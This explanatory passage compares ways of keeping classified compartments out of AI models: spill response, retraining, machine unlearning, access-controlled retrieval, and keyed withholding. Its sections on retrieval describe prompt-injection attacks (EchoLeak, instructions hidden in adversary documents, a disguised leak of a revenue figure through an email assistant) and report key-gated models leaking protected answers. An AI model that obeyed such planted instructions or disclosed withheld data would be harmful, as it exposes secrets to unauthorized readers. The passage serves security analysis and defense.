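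The separate channel matters because if the response team discusses the clerk in a chat tool whose logs feed later training, it puts the name back into the next model.

Isolating a model takes it away from everyone, including analysts whose work has nothing to do with ports. CNSS wants agencies to keep operating while they respond to a spill, so it helps to have an earlier, clean version ready.

Meanwhile, the number of copies and derived models grows. Training software saves the weights at intervals, engineers make compressed copies for smaller machines, and another office may have trained an adapter on top of the contaminated model. If developers used the contaminated model's answers to train a second model, that model may reproduce the clerk's name even though its training set contained no C reports. In a federated project like the one at the three weapons laboratories, a spill at one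 site could spread to the others the next time the sites' weights are averaged.

CNSS also asks which individuals had access to the information. In the strict sense of the executive order, that is everyone who could query the model. Searching the query logs for the clerk's name narrows the list to people who received it, but misses answers that describe him without naming him. Logs also can't show that a C report influenced an answer about something else. Reviewers must be admitted to C to do the search, and any log that contains the name becomes a C record.

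#### What eradication would mean

CNSS lists seven possible remedies, from deleting a file to giving up the storage device. The easiest for a model is to relabel it and move it to a suitable system. If the agency marks the model with A and C, analysts who belong to both can keep using it, but Ana can't. CNSS's *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* (2006) already requires something similar in the short term, by treating affected media as classified at the level of the spilled information until the response is complete.

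The instruction also lets an agency postpone cleaning a system that stays under its control, unless the owner of the information objects. The agency must still isolate the spill and prevent unauthorized access. It can do this for years by keeping a contaminated drive in a safe, but it can postpone cleaning a contaminated model only if it switches the model off or restricts it to people with access to C.

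Another remedy on the list is to remove the information by approved technical means that make it unrecoverable. NIST sets a similar standard for cleaning storage media, which is that nobody can retrieve or reconstruct the contents afterward. It notes that National Security Agency standards govern the process for classified information. Destroying every copy of the weights makes the information in them unrecoverable. Removing C while keeping the rest of the model is much harder to do and to prove.

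NIST's catalog includes an optional ban on storage devices that are hard to clean, such as solid state drives. An agency that applied the same reasoning to models would not train one on anything it might later have to remove.

### Retraining all or part of the model

The surest remedy that leaves the agency with a usable model is to destroy the contaminated one and train another without the misfiled reports. If the spill happened during fine-tuning, engineers can start again from the untouched commercial model. A spill during pretraining costs far more to fix, because they must repeat pretraining and everything built on it.

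Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale* that a model's weights alone can't prove whether a particular document helped to produce them. To verify that retraining worked, an inspector therefore needs records of the run, including the list of training documents and evidence that the engineers followed it.

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced sharded training, known as SISA, which aims to reduce the computation needed for retraining. Developers divide the documents into shards and train one model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. Every model receives each question, and software combines their answers. To remove a document, the developers retrain only the model for its shard, starting from weights they saved before training on that document. The laboratories' federated project would not qualify as SISA.

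With n shards of equal size, removing one document takes at most about 1/n of the compute of full training. But *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) notes that each answer then takes about n times as much compute, because n models must process the question. The agency needs this extra compute for every question, whether or not a spill ever happens.

The saving also shrinks when the documents to be removed are scattered. If k documents fall into shards at random, the expected number of affected shards is

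n(1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ).

With 20 shards, one document affects one shard, 12 documents affect about 9, and 50 affect about 18. Sorting the shards by subject would keep related reports together, but a misfiled report is likely to be in the wrong shard.

*DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA as impractical for large language models because it needs too much computing power and memory, and states that performance falls as the number of shards grows. *SoK* (2026), a survey, finds that later refinements have reduced the resources needed for retraining but have not removed the basic trade-off.

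Abdullah X tested a different way to get an exact result. The training software records the order of the documents, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment. To remove documents, it returns to a copy of the model saved before any of them appeared and replays the rest of the run without them. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay removed a random 5 percent of the examples and matched a separate reference run in every weight.

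This works only if the developers set up the recording before training, and the tests used a single processor with fixed software. Replay must begin before the earliest unwanted document, so if the unwanted documents are scattered through the training data, developers may have to repeat nearly the whole training run.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to adjust a model's existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on certain documents. Training is partly random, so exact unlearning must produce each possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining without those documents would. Approximate unlearning allows a small, stated difference between the two probabilities.

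Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that many unlearning methods only suppress an answer. These methods make the forgotten text less probable, replace it with a different answer, or teach the model to say that it doesn't know. A model can therefore pass a test of whether it gives the answer while the information remains in its weights. After a spill, the agency can remove C from the model's label only if the information is gone from the weights.

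Two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, shaped the early tests of unlearning. TOFU, from 2024, uses facts about invented authors, so researchers know that the model learned them from the test data. It compares how much the unlearned model and one retrained without the facts favor correct answers over wrong ones. MUSE uses news articles and books, and its measures include copied text, knowledge of the content and membership inference. Yoon and colleagues approve of the comparison with a retrained model, but note that later papers often drop it and count any failure to answer as forgetting. MUSE's scores for copying and knowledge also treat lower as better, although a retrained model would still get some answers right.

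#### Whether the knowledge returns

More recent experiments test what happens when someone changes a model again after unlearning. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. Before unlearning, its accuracy on the text to be forgotten was 78.9 percent. One method lowered this to between 66.2 and 71.0 percent, depending on the settings. A single round of fine-tuning on the same text brought it back to about 77 percent.

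Fine-tuning on the forgotten text might have restored performance by teaching the text again, which would make the recovery weak evidence that the knowledge had survived. The cleanest check is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw the text and compare the two. But Xu and colleagues also found that the model's internal processing had changed little after a single unlearning request, and that training on other material restored performance too, though more slowly. That is hard to explain if the knowledge was gone. They found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, so lasting removal may be possible, but they describe it as exceptionally difficult.

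Compressing a model can bring back unlearned knowledge without further training. To fit a model on smaller machines, engineers often round each weight to one of 16 values (4-bit rounding). *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each weight of an 8-billion-parameter model by about one millionth, while the rounding step is more than 800 times as large. Nearly every weight therefore rounds to the value it would have had without the unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) measured this overlap at more than 99.9 percent for standard methods.

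Compressing an unlearned model can restore much of the knowledge that was removed. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on MUSE's news articles, unlearned models kept about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge on average, and about 54 percent after compression to 4 bits. *QUAIL* reports recovery above 80 percent in some settings. An agency that certified a model as clean and then compressed it for use on a ship could accidentally restore the removed knowledge.

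Several groups have designed unlearning methods to survive compression. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept MUSE's score for copied text low after compression, at 5.79 for news and 0.87 for books. The knowledge score fell for books but rose for news, from about 19 to 28.80. That rise is hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison, but the knowledge score matters more for the clerk, because an analyst needs only his name.

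Developers ran these tests on their own methods, and a method that survives compression may not survive further training. On this evidence, unlearning may be a useful stopgap while engineers retrain, but it can't justify removing C from the label.

### One incident from discovery to closure

Suppose an agency has carried out the plan The Decoder described and fine-tuned a commercial model on 10,000 reports from A, training on each report three times. Twelve of the reports are mismarked and belong in C. Three hundred analysts use the model for six weeks. Then Dia asks about the port, and the answer names the clerk as the source of the photographs.

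Dia belongs to C and recognizes the problem, so she tells the security officer in person. The officer takes the model offline and restores the previous version, which predates the 12 reports. The owner of the C information confirms that the name is correct, and engineers trace the reports through the list of training documents. They also find three saved versions of the weights, a compressed copy on a laptop, and an adapter that another office trained on top of the model.

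At five questions per analyst per working day, the log holds about 45,000 answers. Reviewers with access to compartment C find the clerk's name in nine of them, which went to four analysts, including Ana. NIST's control calls for telling people exposed to spilled information about the rules and restrictions that now apply to them. Briefing only those four would confirm that the name is correct, so the officer briefs everyone who asked about the port.

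The agency then compares remedies. No public price exists for such a job, so the table uses the original fine-tuning run as its unit, with a value of 1. The figures are based on 20 equal shards, with each affected shard retrained in full.

| Remedy | Training cost | Other costs | Could Ana use the model again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel it with A and C | 0 | Analysts outside C lose the model | No |
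| Unlearn the 12 reports | Probably under 0.01 | Repeated testing, with no accepted standard for passing | No, on current evidence |
| Retrain the affected shards | 0.05 if all 12 are in one shard, about 0.46 if scattered | About 20 times the cost per answer from the first day | Yes |
| Replay the recorded run | About 0.97 | Recording must have been in place | Yes |
| Destroy and retrain | About 1 | New tests and a new approval | Yes |

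Replay saves almost no computation here because, with three passes over the training data, all 12 reports appear in the first third of the run, and the earliest appears on average about 3 percent of the way through.

Full retraining is the obvious choice for this agency because it had not set up shards or recording, and fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining. Engineers remove the 12 reports, check the markings on the rest and fine-tune a new model from the commercial one. They then ask the new model about the photographs and calculate the probability it gives the clerk's name, which should be no higher than for his colleagues' names.

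Once the new model is approved, the agency destroys the old weights, the saved versions and the copy on the laptop. The other office must retrain its adapter. The final report goes to the owner of the C information with a recommendation for preventing a recurrence, probably a check of markings before each training run. CNSS also requires an assessment of the damage to national security. That assessment may stay open much longer, because four analysts still know who took the photographs.

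### Withdrawn access and recalled documents

A model can also hold information that a user isn't allowed to see even if no mistake was made in training. Suppose Ben has access to compartments A and B, then changes jobs and loses access to B. On a file server, an administrator removes him from one list, and he keeps his A files. If his model was trained on both compartments, he must lose the whole model, including its help with A, unless the agency also maintains a version trained without B. The weights don't need cleaning, because people who still have access to both compartments may go on using them.

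An allied service that shared a report might withdraw it after deciding that it exposes a source, and the recall would affect every user of the model. C4ISRNET's *Why agencies need to prevent a classified spillage* describes a similar duty for information that becomes classified after release. The originator notifies the holders, who purge it from their unclassified systems. No public rule appears to state what purging would require for a model already trained on the document. The model was lawful when the agency trained it, so officials could disagree about whether the recall turns its weights into a spill, though the available remedies are the same either way.

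Whether a remedy is good enough depends on the reason for the recall. If the service wants to protect a source, the agency must prevent anyone from obtaining the identifying details. If the service has learned that the source invented everything, the agency also needs to remove the report's influence on the model's judgments. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorized solutions to math problems, which might stop answering those problems but keep the general skill it gained from them. Similarly, a model might never repeat a fabricated report but still overestimate how many missile parts pass through the port.

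Frequent recalls would make exact removal expensive. If one report were recalled each week, an agency that retrained the model every time would need 52 training runs a year. It could retrain every quarter instead, but a recalled report would then stay in the weights for six or seven weeks on average, and the agency would have to restrict the model or accept the risk until the next run.

Repeated unlearning can damage a model's other abilities. Xu and colleagues tested sequences of up to 100 unlearning requests, and under some settings the models lost much of their ability on material they were supposed to keep. In the worst cases, further training didn't restore it. An agency that expects an ally to recall many reports would do better to leave that ally's reports out of training.

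## Fine-tuning compared with access-controlled retrieval

If an agency keeps an ally's report out of training, access-controlled retrieval can still fetch it for analysts who are allowed to read it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default when companies want answers about documents that the model's vendor did not train on. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, works this way. Microsoft says its models don't learn from a customer's data or questions unless the customer's administrator chooses to share them.

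### One question from Ben

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software cuts each document into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It stores each passage and its embedding with a record of who may read the document. In one of Microsoft's designs, that record is a list of user IDs.

Ben, who belongs to A and B, then asks which ports handled missile parts in March.

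1. Ben logs in, and the system identifies him from his credentials. It can't rely on a name typed into the chat, because Ana could type Ben's.
2. The system looks up his clearance, his compartments, his nationality and the case files that his work requires.
3. The search software excludes every passage he may not read.
4. It ranks the remaining passages by how closely they match the question and selects the best few.
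5. The system checks his permissions again and places the passages in the input window with the question.
6. The model writes an answer that cites the passages, and the system labels it.
7. The system logs the question, the passages, the answer and its label.

Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a commercial version of the third step, in which the service compares the user's identity, groups and roles with permission data stored in the index.

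The system has to filter passages before ranking them. Suppose it instead picked the five best passages in the whole index and then removed the ones Ben may not read. If three came from C, he would get only two passages, even if A and B held dozens of useful ones. He would also learn from the gap that something hidden matched his question, much as Ana learned from the rejected entry for voyage 114 that a secret record existed. Filtering first doesn't remove every such clue, because some keyword searches give extra weight to words that are rare across the whole index, so C documents can affect how A documents rank.

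A separate index for each compartment would prevent that, but a report marked A and B would need its own index or a copy in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separate indexes only for the most restricted material and filtering by stored permissions for the rest. It accepts filtering after the search as a backup. If that is the only filter, a single failure puts forbidden text into the model's input.

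#### Why the model must not see the text

An agency could let the model read everything and tell it to keep C from Ben. The model's behavior would then be the only safeguard. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain a model once it has the text.

A filter that acts earlier also satisfies Bell and LaPadula's write rule. If the weights contain nothing classified and the input contains only what Ben may read, the model can run at Ben's own label, and nobody has to trust it to withhold information from him. The filter becomes the trusted program instead, but it compares labels by a fixed rule, which inspectors can verify far more easily than a language model's behavior.

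The database software can enforce the rule. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which this cut leakage between customers from 0.2 percent to zero across 1,000 queries. The zero is weak evidence by itself, because a system that leaked on 0.2 percent of queries would still show no leaks in 1,000 independent queries about one time in seven. The better reason for confidence is that the database never returns a row whose label fails the check.

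#### The answer's label and the log

The answer should carry the combined label of every passage in the input window, including any left from earlier in the conversation. If Ben's question retrieves two A passages and one B passage, the answer is labeled Top Secret with A and B. The passages the answer cites aren't enough to determine its label, because the model could have used the others without citing them.

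Similarly, Kusenberg (2026) reports in *Copilot Created the Document* that, since a release on July 1, 2026, files generated by Copilot have inherited the highest sensitivity label in the data used. In his test, a report on an invented company takeover was marked Highly Confidential without him setting a label. Using the highest label is enough when labels form a single ranking, but a file that draws on several compartments must carry the labels of all of them.

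The log makes a mistake much easier to trace than with a trained model. According to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, administrators can search Copilot's questions, answers and citations. If the 12 misfiled C reports from the port incident had been in an index, investigators could have listed every answer for which the system retrieved a passage from them. With the fine-tuned model, they had to search 45,000 answers for the clerk's name. The log also needs protection, because it records everyone's sessions and therefore contains material from every compartment.

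#### When Ben loses access to B

When an administrator removes compartment B from Ben's permissions, his next search excludes passages from B, and he keeps using the same model. If an ally recalls a report, the agency deletes the document, its passages and their embeddings, and can use the log to find earlier answers that used the report.

A permission change takes effect at once only if the system checks current permissions. For SharePoint, its file-sharing service, Microsoft offers one search that checks live permissions and another that uses a copy made when the documents were indexed, which can be out of date. According to *Copilot Connector Permissions*, a help page for the document-management product Therefore, permission changes usually take three to six hours to reach Copilot. A user disabled in Therefore keeps their Copilot permissions until an administrator also disables the account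 in Microsoft's directory. An agency that dismisses someone under suspicion can't wait six hours, so it should also close the person's open sessions.

### Where retrieval still leaks

Retrieval enforces existing permissions, even when they are wrong. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Copilot shows employees only files they already have permission to view, but that many can view far more than anyone intended. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that he had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. Agents "don't get frustrated or tired," as Bargury put it, so they can find files that employees could always have found but that few looked for because the search took so long.

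Technical limits can cause the same problem. Microsoft's search service supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and might not enforce any beyond that. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some designs remain vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of document labels are wrong. Software that infers what is confidential does worse than software that uses stored labels. One kind of filter caught only about 74 percent of what it should have when users left out the project's name.

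If 1 percent of 4,000 C reports are mistakenly marked A, Ana can retrieve those 40 reports. Correcting the markings ends that access once the index updates, though Ana will still know whatever she has read.

Controls added on top of permissions can also fail. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes an error, first noticed in January 2026, that let Copilot summarize emails marked confidential in users' own drafts and sent folders, even though company policies were supposed to keep it away from them. Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, which is consistent with the report because the users had written the emails themselves.

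#### The index and old conversations

An index needs the combined label of everything in it. It usually contains the passages themselves, and the embeddings alone reveal something about the text, because someone who has them can embed a guess and check whether any of them are close to it. *SoK: Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) recommends access controls on embeddings as well as documents. Ana can search a shared index through the filter, but the engineers who maintain it need access to A, B and C.

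Retrieved text can also remain in a conversation after the user loses access to its source. If Ben continues Monday's conversation after losing access to B on Tuesday, Monday's B passages may still be in the input window. Some assistants also save notes for later conversations, which can cause a problem even for Dia. If she opens a session with only A so that she can write to Ana, the assistant might load a note from her work on C. The system should give each note the combined label of everything in the window when the model wrote it, and load the note only into sessions whose label dominates the note's label.

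#### Instructions hidden in documents

A retrieved document can contain text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, let attackers get Copilot to send out sensitive information without any action by the user, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

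Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reports that another flaw exposed company files and authentication codes a year after the fix.

A classified network with no internet connection would stop data from leaving over the internet, but hidden instructions could still get in, because intelligence agencies collect documents that their adversaries wrote. Instructions in such a document could make the assistant put C information into a reply that Dia is drafting to Ana. The permission filter would not stop this, because Dia is allowed to read C.

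### Microsoft's rule for shared assistants

In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose checking the permissions of everyone in an interaction, including the people who will receive the answer. They work for Microsoft, which sells a product based on the idea. Their position paper reports no measured leak rates. It argues against unrestricted fine-tuning by citing earlier extraction experiments and giving an example in which a model trained on personnel records reveals pay policies to an employee outside that department.

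For retrieval, Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack on an email assistant. An outsider writes to an employee, Alice, who asks her assistant to draft a reply. The draft contains a confidential revenue figure in a disguised form. Alice doesn't notice it and sends the reply, so the outsider obtains the figure without access to her mailbox. The paper describes the same danger in shared documents, where one author's assistant may add information that another author isn't allowed to see.

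Most existing defenses try to recognize a malicious instruction or a sensitive answer. Bhatt and colleagues object that these defenses work only some of the time, and that a malicious request may look exactly like a legitimate one from Alice's manager. The two requests differ in who will receive the information, and software can check that without understanding the text.

Under their retrieval rule, the system may give the model a document only if every participant may read it. If the outsider copies in a third person, the system checks that person too. In a shared document, it checks everyone with read access. When someone lacks permission, the system leaves the document out or, if Alice reviews drafts before they are sent, asks for her explicit consent. A classified system could not rely on the user's consent, because Dia has no authority to admit Ana to C.

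For users with labels (ℓ₁, K₁) to (ℓₙ, Kₙ), the system may retrieve only documents whose labels are dominated by

(min(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ), K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ).

A model trained on several documents falls under every compartment that any of those documents belongs to, while a conversation among several people can only use material from compartments that all of them can access.

| People in the session | Compartments available for retrieval |
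|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | A |
| Ben and Dia | A and B |
| Cho and Dia | C |
| Ben and Cho | None |
| All four | None |

#### The rule for fine-tuning

Under the paper's rule, a fine-tuned model may go only to people authorized to read every document in its training set. The rule gives the same result as the combined label, except that it can be stricter because an access list can also record need-to-know.

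If Ana, Ben, Cho and Dia all use a model, the agency may not train it on anything from A, B or C, because no compartment is open to all four of them. It may train the model only on uncompartmented documents that all four need for their work. When no fine-tuned model is open to everyone in a conversation, the paper proposes switching to a general-purpose public model.

The agency could instead train a model for some of them. Bhatt and colleagues represent the choice as a network that links each user to every document that user may read. A safe model corresponds to a biclique, a group of users and a group of documents in which every user is linked to every document. The agency can compare candidates by multiplying the number of users by the number of documents in each. Suppose compartment A holds 10,000 reports, B holds 6,000 and C holds 4,000, with no report in more than one.

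| Users of the model | Reports it may learn from | Users × reports |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, Ben and Dia | 10,000 from A | 30,000 |
| Ben and Dia | 16,000 from A and B | 32,000 |
| Cho and Dia | 4,000 from C | 8,000 |
| Dia | All 20,000 | 20,000 |

The model for Ben and Dia scores highest. If B had only 4,000 reports, that model's score would fall to 28,000 and the model for Ana, Ben and Dia would score highest. The measure counts every report and every user equally, so it doesn't account for whether Cho's work matters more than everyone else's. Finding the best biclique in a large organization can also take an impractical amount of computing. Microsoft's method starts with each existing access list, finds the documents that everyone on it may read, and then adds any other users who may read them all.

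The paper describes its guarantee as provable, which is true for documents if the access lists are correct. The guarantee doesn't cover conclusions drawn from those documents, since a model trained on A and B could still infer the clerk's name and reveal it to Ben.

The rule also bars models that may pose very little risk. If a single number from C appeared once in training, Ana could not use the model, even though Tan and colleagues' results suggest that she would be very unlikely to extract it. A company might reasonably accept that risk for a sales figure, but in the clerk's case the rule seems right until someone can measure the risk to particular names much more reliably.

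#### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft applies the rule in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents. Microsoft describes it as an early-access preview for a limited set of customers. The product leaves out any file that the model's intended user groups can't open, and suggests other groups so that the model can safely learn more. Microsoft still advises customers to treat each model "as a copy of the trained data".

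The system uses the file permissions in force on the day of training. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, it trains on a snapshot that doesn't reflect later changes to the files, and the files' retention and data loss policies don't apply to the snapshot. The owner can change who may use the assistant at any time, so the file permissions are still respected only if someone checks new users against the old training set.

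An administrator can block the assistant immediately. Deleting it also deletes the model and the snapshot, but the guide includes no way to remove a single document from the weights. If someone makes a valid request under European privacy law to delete their data, the customer has to retrain the model. Bhatt and colleagues leave access lists that change or contain errors to future work.

### Which method gives better answers

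*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval in three models of about 7 billion parameters, using questions about 2024 events that occurred after the models' training data ended. Each question required combining several facts and had four answer choices, so guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | No new information | Further training on the articles | Retrieval | Training on questions and answers |
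|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Further training on the articles, the method closest to simply training a model on an agency's reports, added only 4 to 7 percentage points, while retrieval added 38 to 43. An agency that wants a model to use the information in its reports would therefore do much better to have the model retrieve them than to train it on them.

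Training on questions and answers beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, but the comparison favored training. One AI model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same passages. The trained models had therefore been trained on questions about the tested facts, while the retrieval models saw only three worked examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such training can teach the form of the task as well as its content. They also trained only adapters, so full fine-tuning might produce different results. All three models are old and small by 2026 standards.

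The high scores should also worry an agency because the models correctly answered questions about their training passages without having those passages in the input. If the passages had been C reports, every correct answer that depended on them would have been a potential disclosure.

#### Numbers, style and skill

Fine-tuning teaches some kinds of material better than others. *From Style to Facts* (2025) found that models have much more trouble retaining new facts that involve numbers than ones that involve categories or emotions. It also cites earlier work in which models that had learned "A is B" could not answer when asked about B, or failed to recall a fact buried in a long document. Intelligence reports are full of dates, quantities and coordinates, which retrieval can supply exactly as written. But if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote that passage instead.

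Fine-tuning is better than retrieval for teaching a model style. A few retrieved examples can show a model how an agency writes its assessments, but training on thousands of examples can make it follow that style more consistently. Microsoft describes supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of requests and good responses, mainly as a way to teach structure, tone and the requirements of a task.

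Bhatt and colleagues argue more strongly for fine-tuning. They cite a case study on agriculture to argue that fine-tuning embeds knowledge of a field more effectively than retrieval, which they would use as a supplement. Yang and colleagues' results don't support this for new facts learned from plain text, though knowing a field involves more than recalling recent events.

Training probably helps most with interpreting images. An experienced analyst can recognize a missile launcher under a tarpaulin from its outline, its shadow and the vehicles around it, but may be unable to explain how. Retrieval could supply a few similar pictures, but a model would probably need many labeled examples to learn the same skill. The same argument applies to other tacit skills, such as sensing when a source is repeating a rumor. The experiments above all use text, so none of them test this argument, and Copilot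 Tuning doesn't accept images for training.

### Training the skill and retrieving the facts

An agency could train a model in these skills on material that contains no secrets, then use retrieval for classified facts. Brandon Stackpole's plan begins with unclassified military writing, and an agency could stop there, before the classified reports. It could add reports in the usual format about invented ports and sources. Ana, Ben, Cho and Dia could then share one set of weights, while the filter gave each of them different documents.

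Yang and colleagues' results give this approach some support. Llama 2 7B Instruct had been trained to follow instructions in general, on data that included nothing about the events of 2024. It outscored the ordinary Llama 2 7B by 5 points without retrieval and by 8 points with it, so the general training seems to have helped it use the passages. A better test would be to train a model on questions about some passages, then let it retrieve others it had never seen. That would show how much of the advantage of question-and-answer training comes from skill in using passages and how much from having learned the facts.

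Researchers have for years split knowledge between a model's weights and external documents. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that RETRO, an earlier system, matched larger models by consulting a large external store of text. In *KARLA*, Crespin (2026) goes further by training a model to query a database whenever it is about to state a fact. The model then writes the sentence using the value the database returns.

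If an agency put an access check on each of those lookups, the system's answer to Ana's question about the photographs would be missing the name. The system would still have to handle missing and forbidden values identically, or the gap would confirm that a secret exists. KARLA also addresses a weakness of ordinary retrieval, where a model may rely on what it learned in training even when it has documents to consult.

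Invented training data can contain real secrets. Suppose an analyst with access to C writes a practice report by changing the names in a real one. The new version might still describe a port clerk who photographed missile parts on a night shift, and a model trained on it could learn that the agency has such a source. Writers should therefore work only from unclassified material, and someone with access to C should check the result for resemblances to real reports. A model that has been exposed to C reports shouldn't generate the practice data either.

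Some skills can't be taught without revealing classified information. If analysts recognize a submarine by a sound that only one classified sensor picks up, accurate practice recordings would reveal what the sensor can detect. The agency could train that skill only for people admitted to the sensor's compartment. Writing, summarizing and citing sources don't have this problem, and they probably account for most of what analysts would ask a shared model to do.

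### Cost, and the methods side by side

Retrieval adds text to every prompt. Bhatt and colleagues count this in favor of fine-tuning, which can reduce the text a model must read each time. In Yang and colleagues' setup, retrieval adds four passages of up to 1,000 tokens each. If 300 analysts each asked five questions a day, the model would read as many as 6 million extra tokens per working day.

Fine-tuning with three passes over 10,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each processes 30 million tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading one, so the run uses about as much computation as reading 90 million tokens, or 15 working days of retrieval. Over a quarter with 65 working days, retrieval would use more than four times as much computation as one training run. But if an ally recalled one report a week and the agency retrained each time, the 13 runs would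 use three times as much computation as retrieval. Each new model would also need fresh tests and a new approval, which would probably take longer than the training.

The quality figures in the table come from Yang and colleagues' questions about 2024. The figure in the last column is for Llama 2 7B Instruct, which was trained for general use, not intelligence work.

| | Fine-tuning on classified documents | Retrieval with no added training | Unclassified training with retrieval |
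|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Ben loses the whole model, or the agency retrains it | Takes effect at the next query, or hours later if the index copies permissions | Same as retrieval |
| Audit | A list of training documents, with no link to particular answers | A log of the passages supplied for each answer | Same as retrieval |
| Leakage | Any user may extract something from any training document | Wrong permissions, old conversations, hidden instructions | The same, plus secrets that enter the practice data |
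| Quality on new facts | 32–39% from articles, 81–88% from questions on the same passages | 65–67% | 75% |
| Quality on style and tacit skill | Probably the best, if the training set is large enough | Limited to instructions and examples that fit in the input | Good where unclassified examples resemble the real work |
| Cost | Training, testing and approval after each change | Longer input for every question | One training run, then longer input for every question |

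## Training one model to withhold secrets according to who is asking

If classified facts are kept out of the weights, even Dia, who may see everything, can't use a model that has learned from all three compartments. Another proposal is to train one model on everything and rely on its behavior to keep the compartments apart. Each user logs in, the system gives the model a list of that user's compartments, and the model discloses only what the user is allowed to see. Ana, Ben, Cho and Dia would all use the same weights.

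### The official who briefs everyone

Governments already trust people to withhold secrets according to who is asking. Dia remembers reports from A, B and C when she briefs Ana on A or Cho on C, but she tells each of them only what they may know. Her wider knowledge can also improve the briefings. If a C report has discredited a source Ana relies on, Dia might suggest that Ana look for a second source, without saying why. A model that could do the same would be more useful to Ana than one that had never seen C.

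In computer security, a trusted subject is a person or program that is exempt from the write rule. Dia must follow the rule at her computer, but in conversation she decides what to say. A model that answers all four analysts would be a trusted subject too, but the reasons for trusting Dia don't apply to it.

| Reason to trust Dia | What would have to replace it for a model |
|---|---|
| Investigators examined her past before she got her clearance | Tests of the model's answers, repeated after every round of training |
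| She could lose her job or go to prison for a deliberate leak | Penalties for the people who approve and run the model, since nothing deters the model itself |
| She understands who is in the room, why they are asking and what they could work out | A verified label for each user and a record of what the system has already told them |
| She notices when someone keeps pressing her, and can report it | Software that looks for repeated attempts across sessions |
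| She may realize afterward that she said too much | Reviews of past answers by people admitted to the compartments |

Researchers have worked mostly on training models to withhold information and testing whether they do.

### Teaching a model who is asking

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three open models to prefer a full answer to a protected question when a secret key was present and a refusal when it was missing. The key was a string of ten random tokens, placed in the instructions ahead of an authorized user's question. One test protected medical knowledge, using about 7,300 real questions from an online forum. The other protected 20 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, the unlearning benchmark. For that test, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on all 200 authors, much as an agency's model would learn about C before having to guard it.

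The paper reports accuracy of 94.8 to 98.1 percent on the invented authors, but a model that ignored the key and answered everything would score 90.9 percent, because most of the test questions were ones it should answer. Readers can calculate from the paper's other figures how often the models fully answered a protected question without the key.

| Model | Medical questions | Questions about protected authors |
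|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75% | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 11% |

A medical question is easy to recognize by its subject, but the protected authors can be told apart from the others only by their names. Telling compartments apart is often more like telling the authors apart, since a port clerk in a C report may look much like one in an A report.

Liu and colleagues also tried random wrong keys, and the models refused every protected question. That is hard to reconcile with the leaks that occurred when no key was given. In any case, Ana does not need to guess the key if the model sometimes answers without it. The method uses one fixed key, so it has only two levels of access, and anyone who obtained the key could unlock everything. Liu and colleagues suggest multiple keys as future work.

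*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) hides the signal that identifies who is asking from users. A small model rewrites every question before the main model receives it, favoring one set of less common words for experts and another for laypeople. Even if a layperson imitates an expert's wording, the system rewrites the question in the style assigned to laypeople. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini on public medical and legal questions to answer those in the expert style and refuse those in the lay style. The models still answered trivia questions from both groups.

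GPT-4o refused at least 99.8 percent of laypeople's medical and legal questions, including those from collections it was not trained on. GPT-4.1 mini refused only 57 to 64 percent of medical questions from new collections. When Saha and colleagues fine-tuned that model without the hidden signal, it refused fewer than 1 percent of those questions, so the signal helps.

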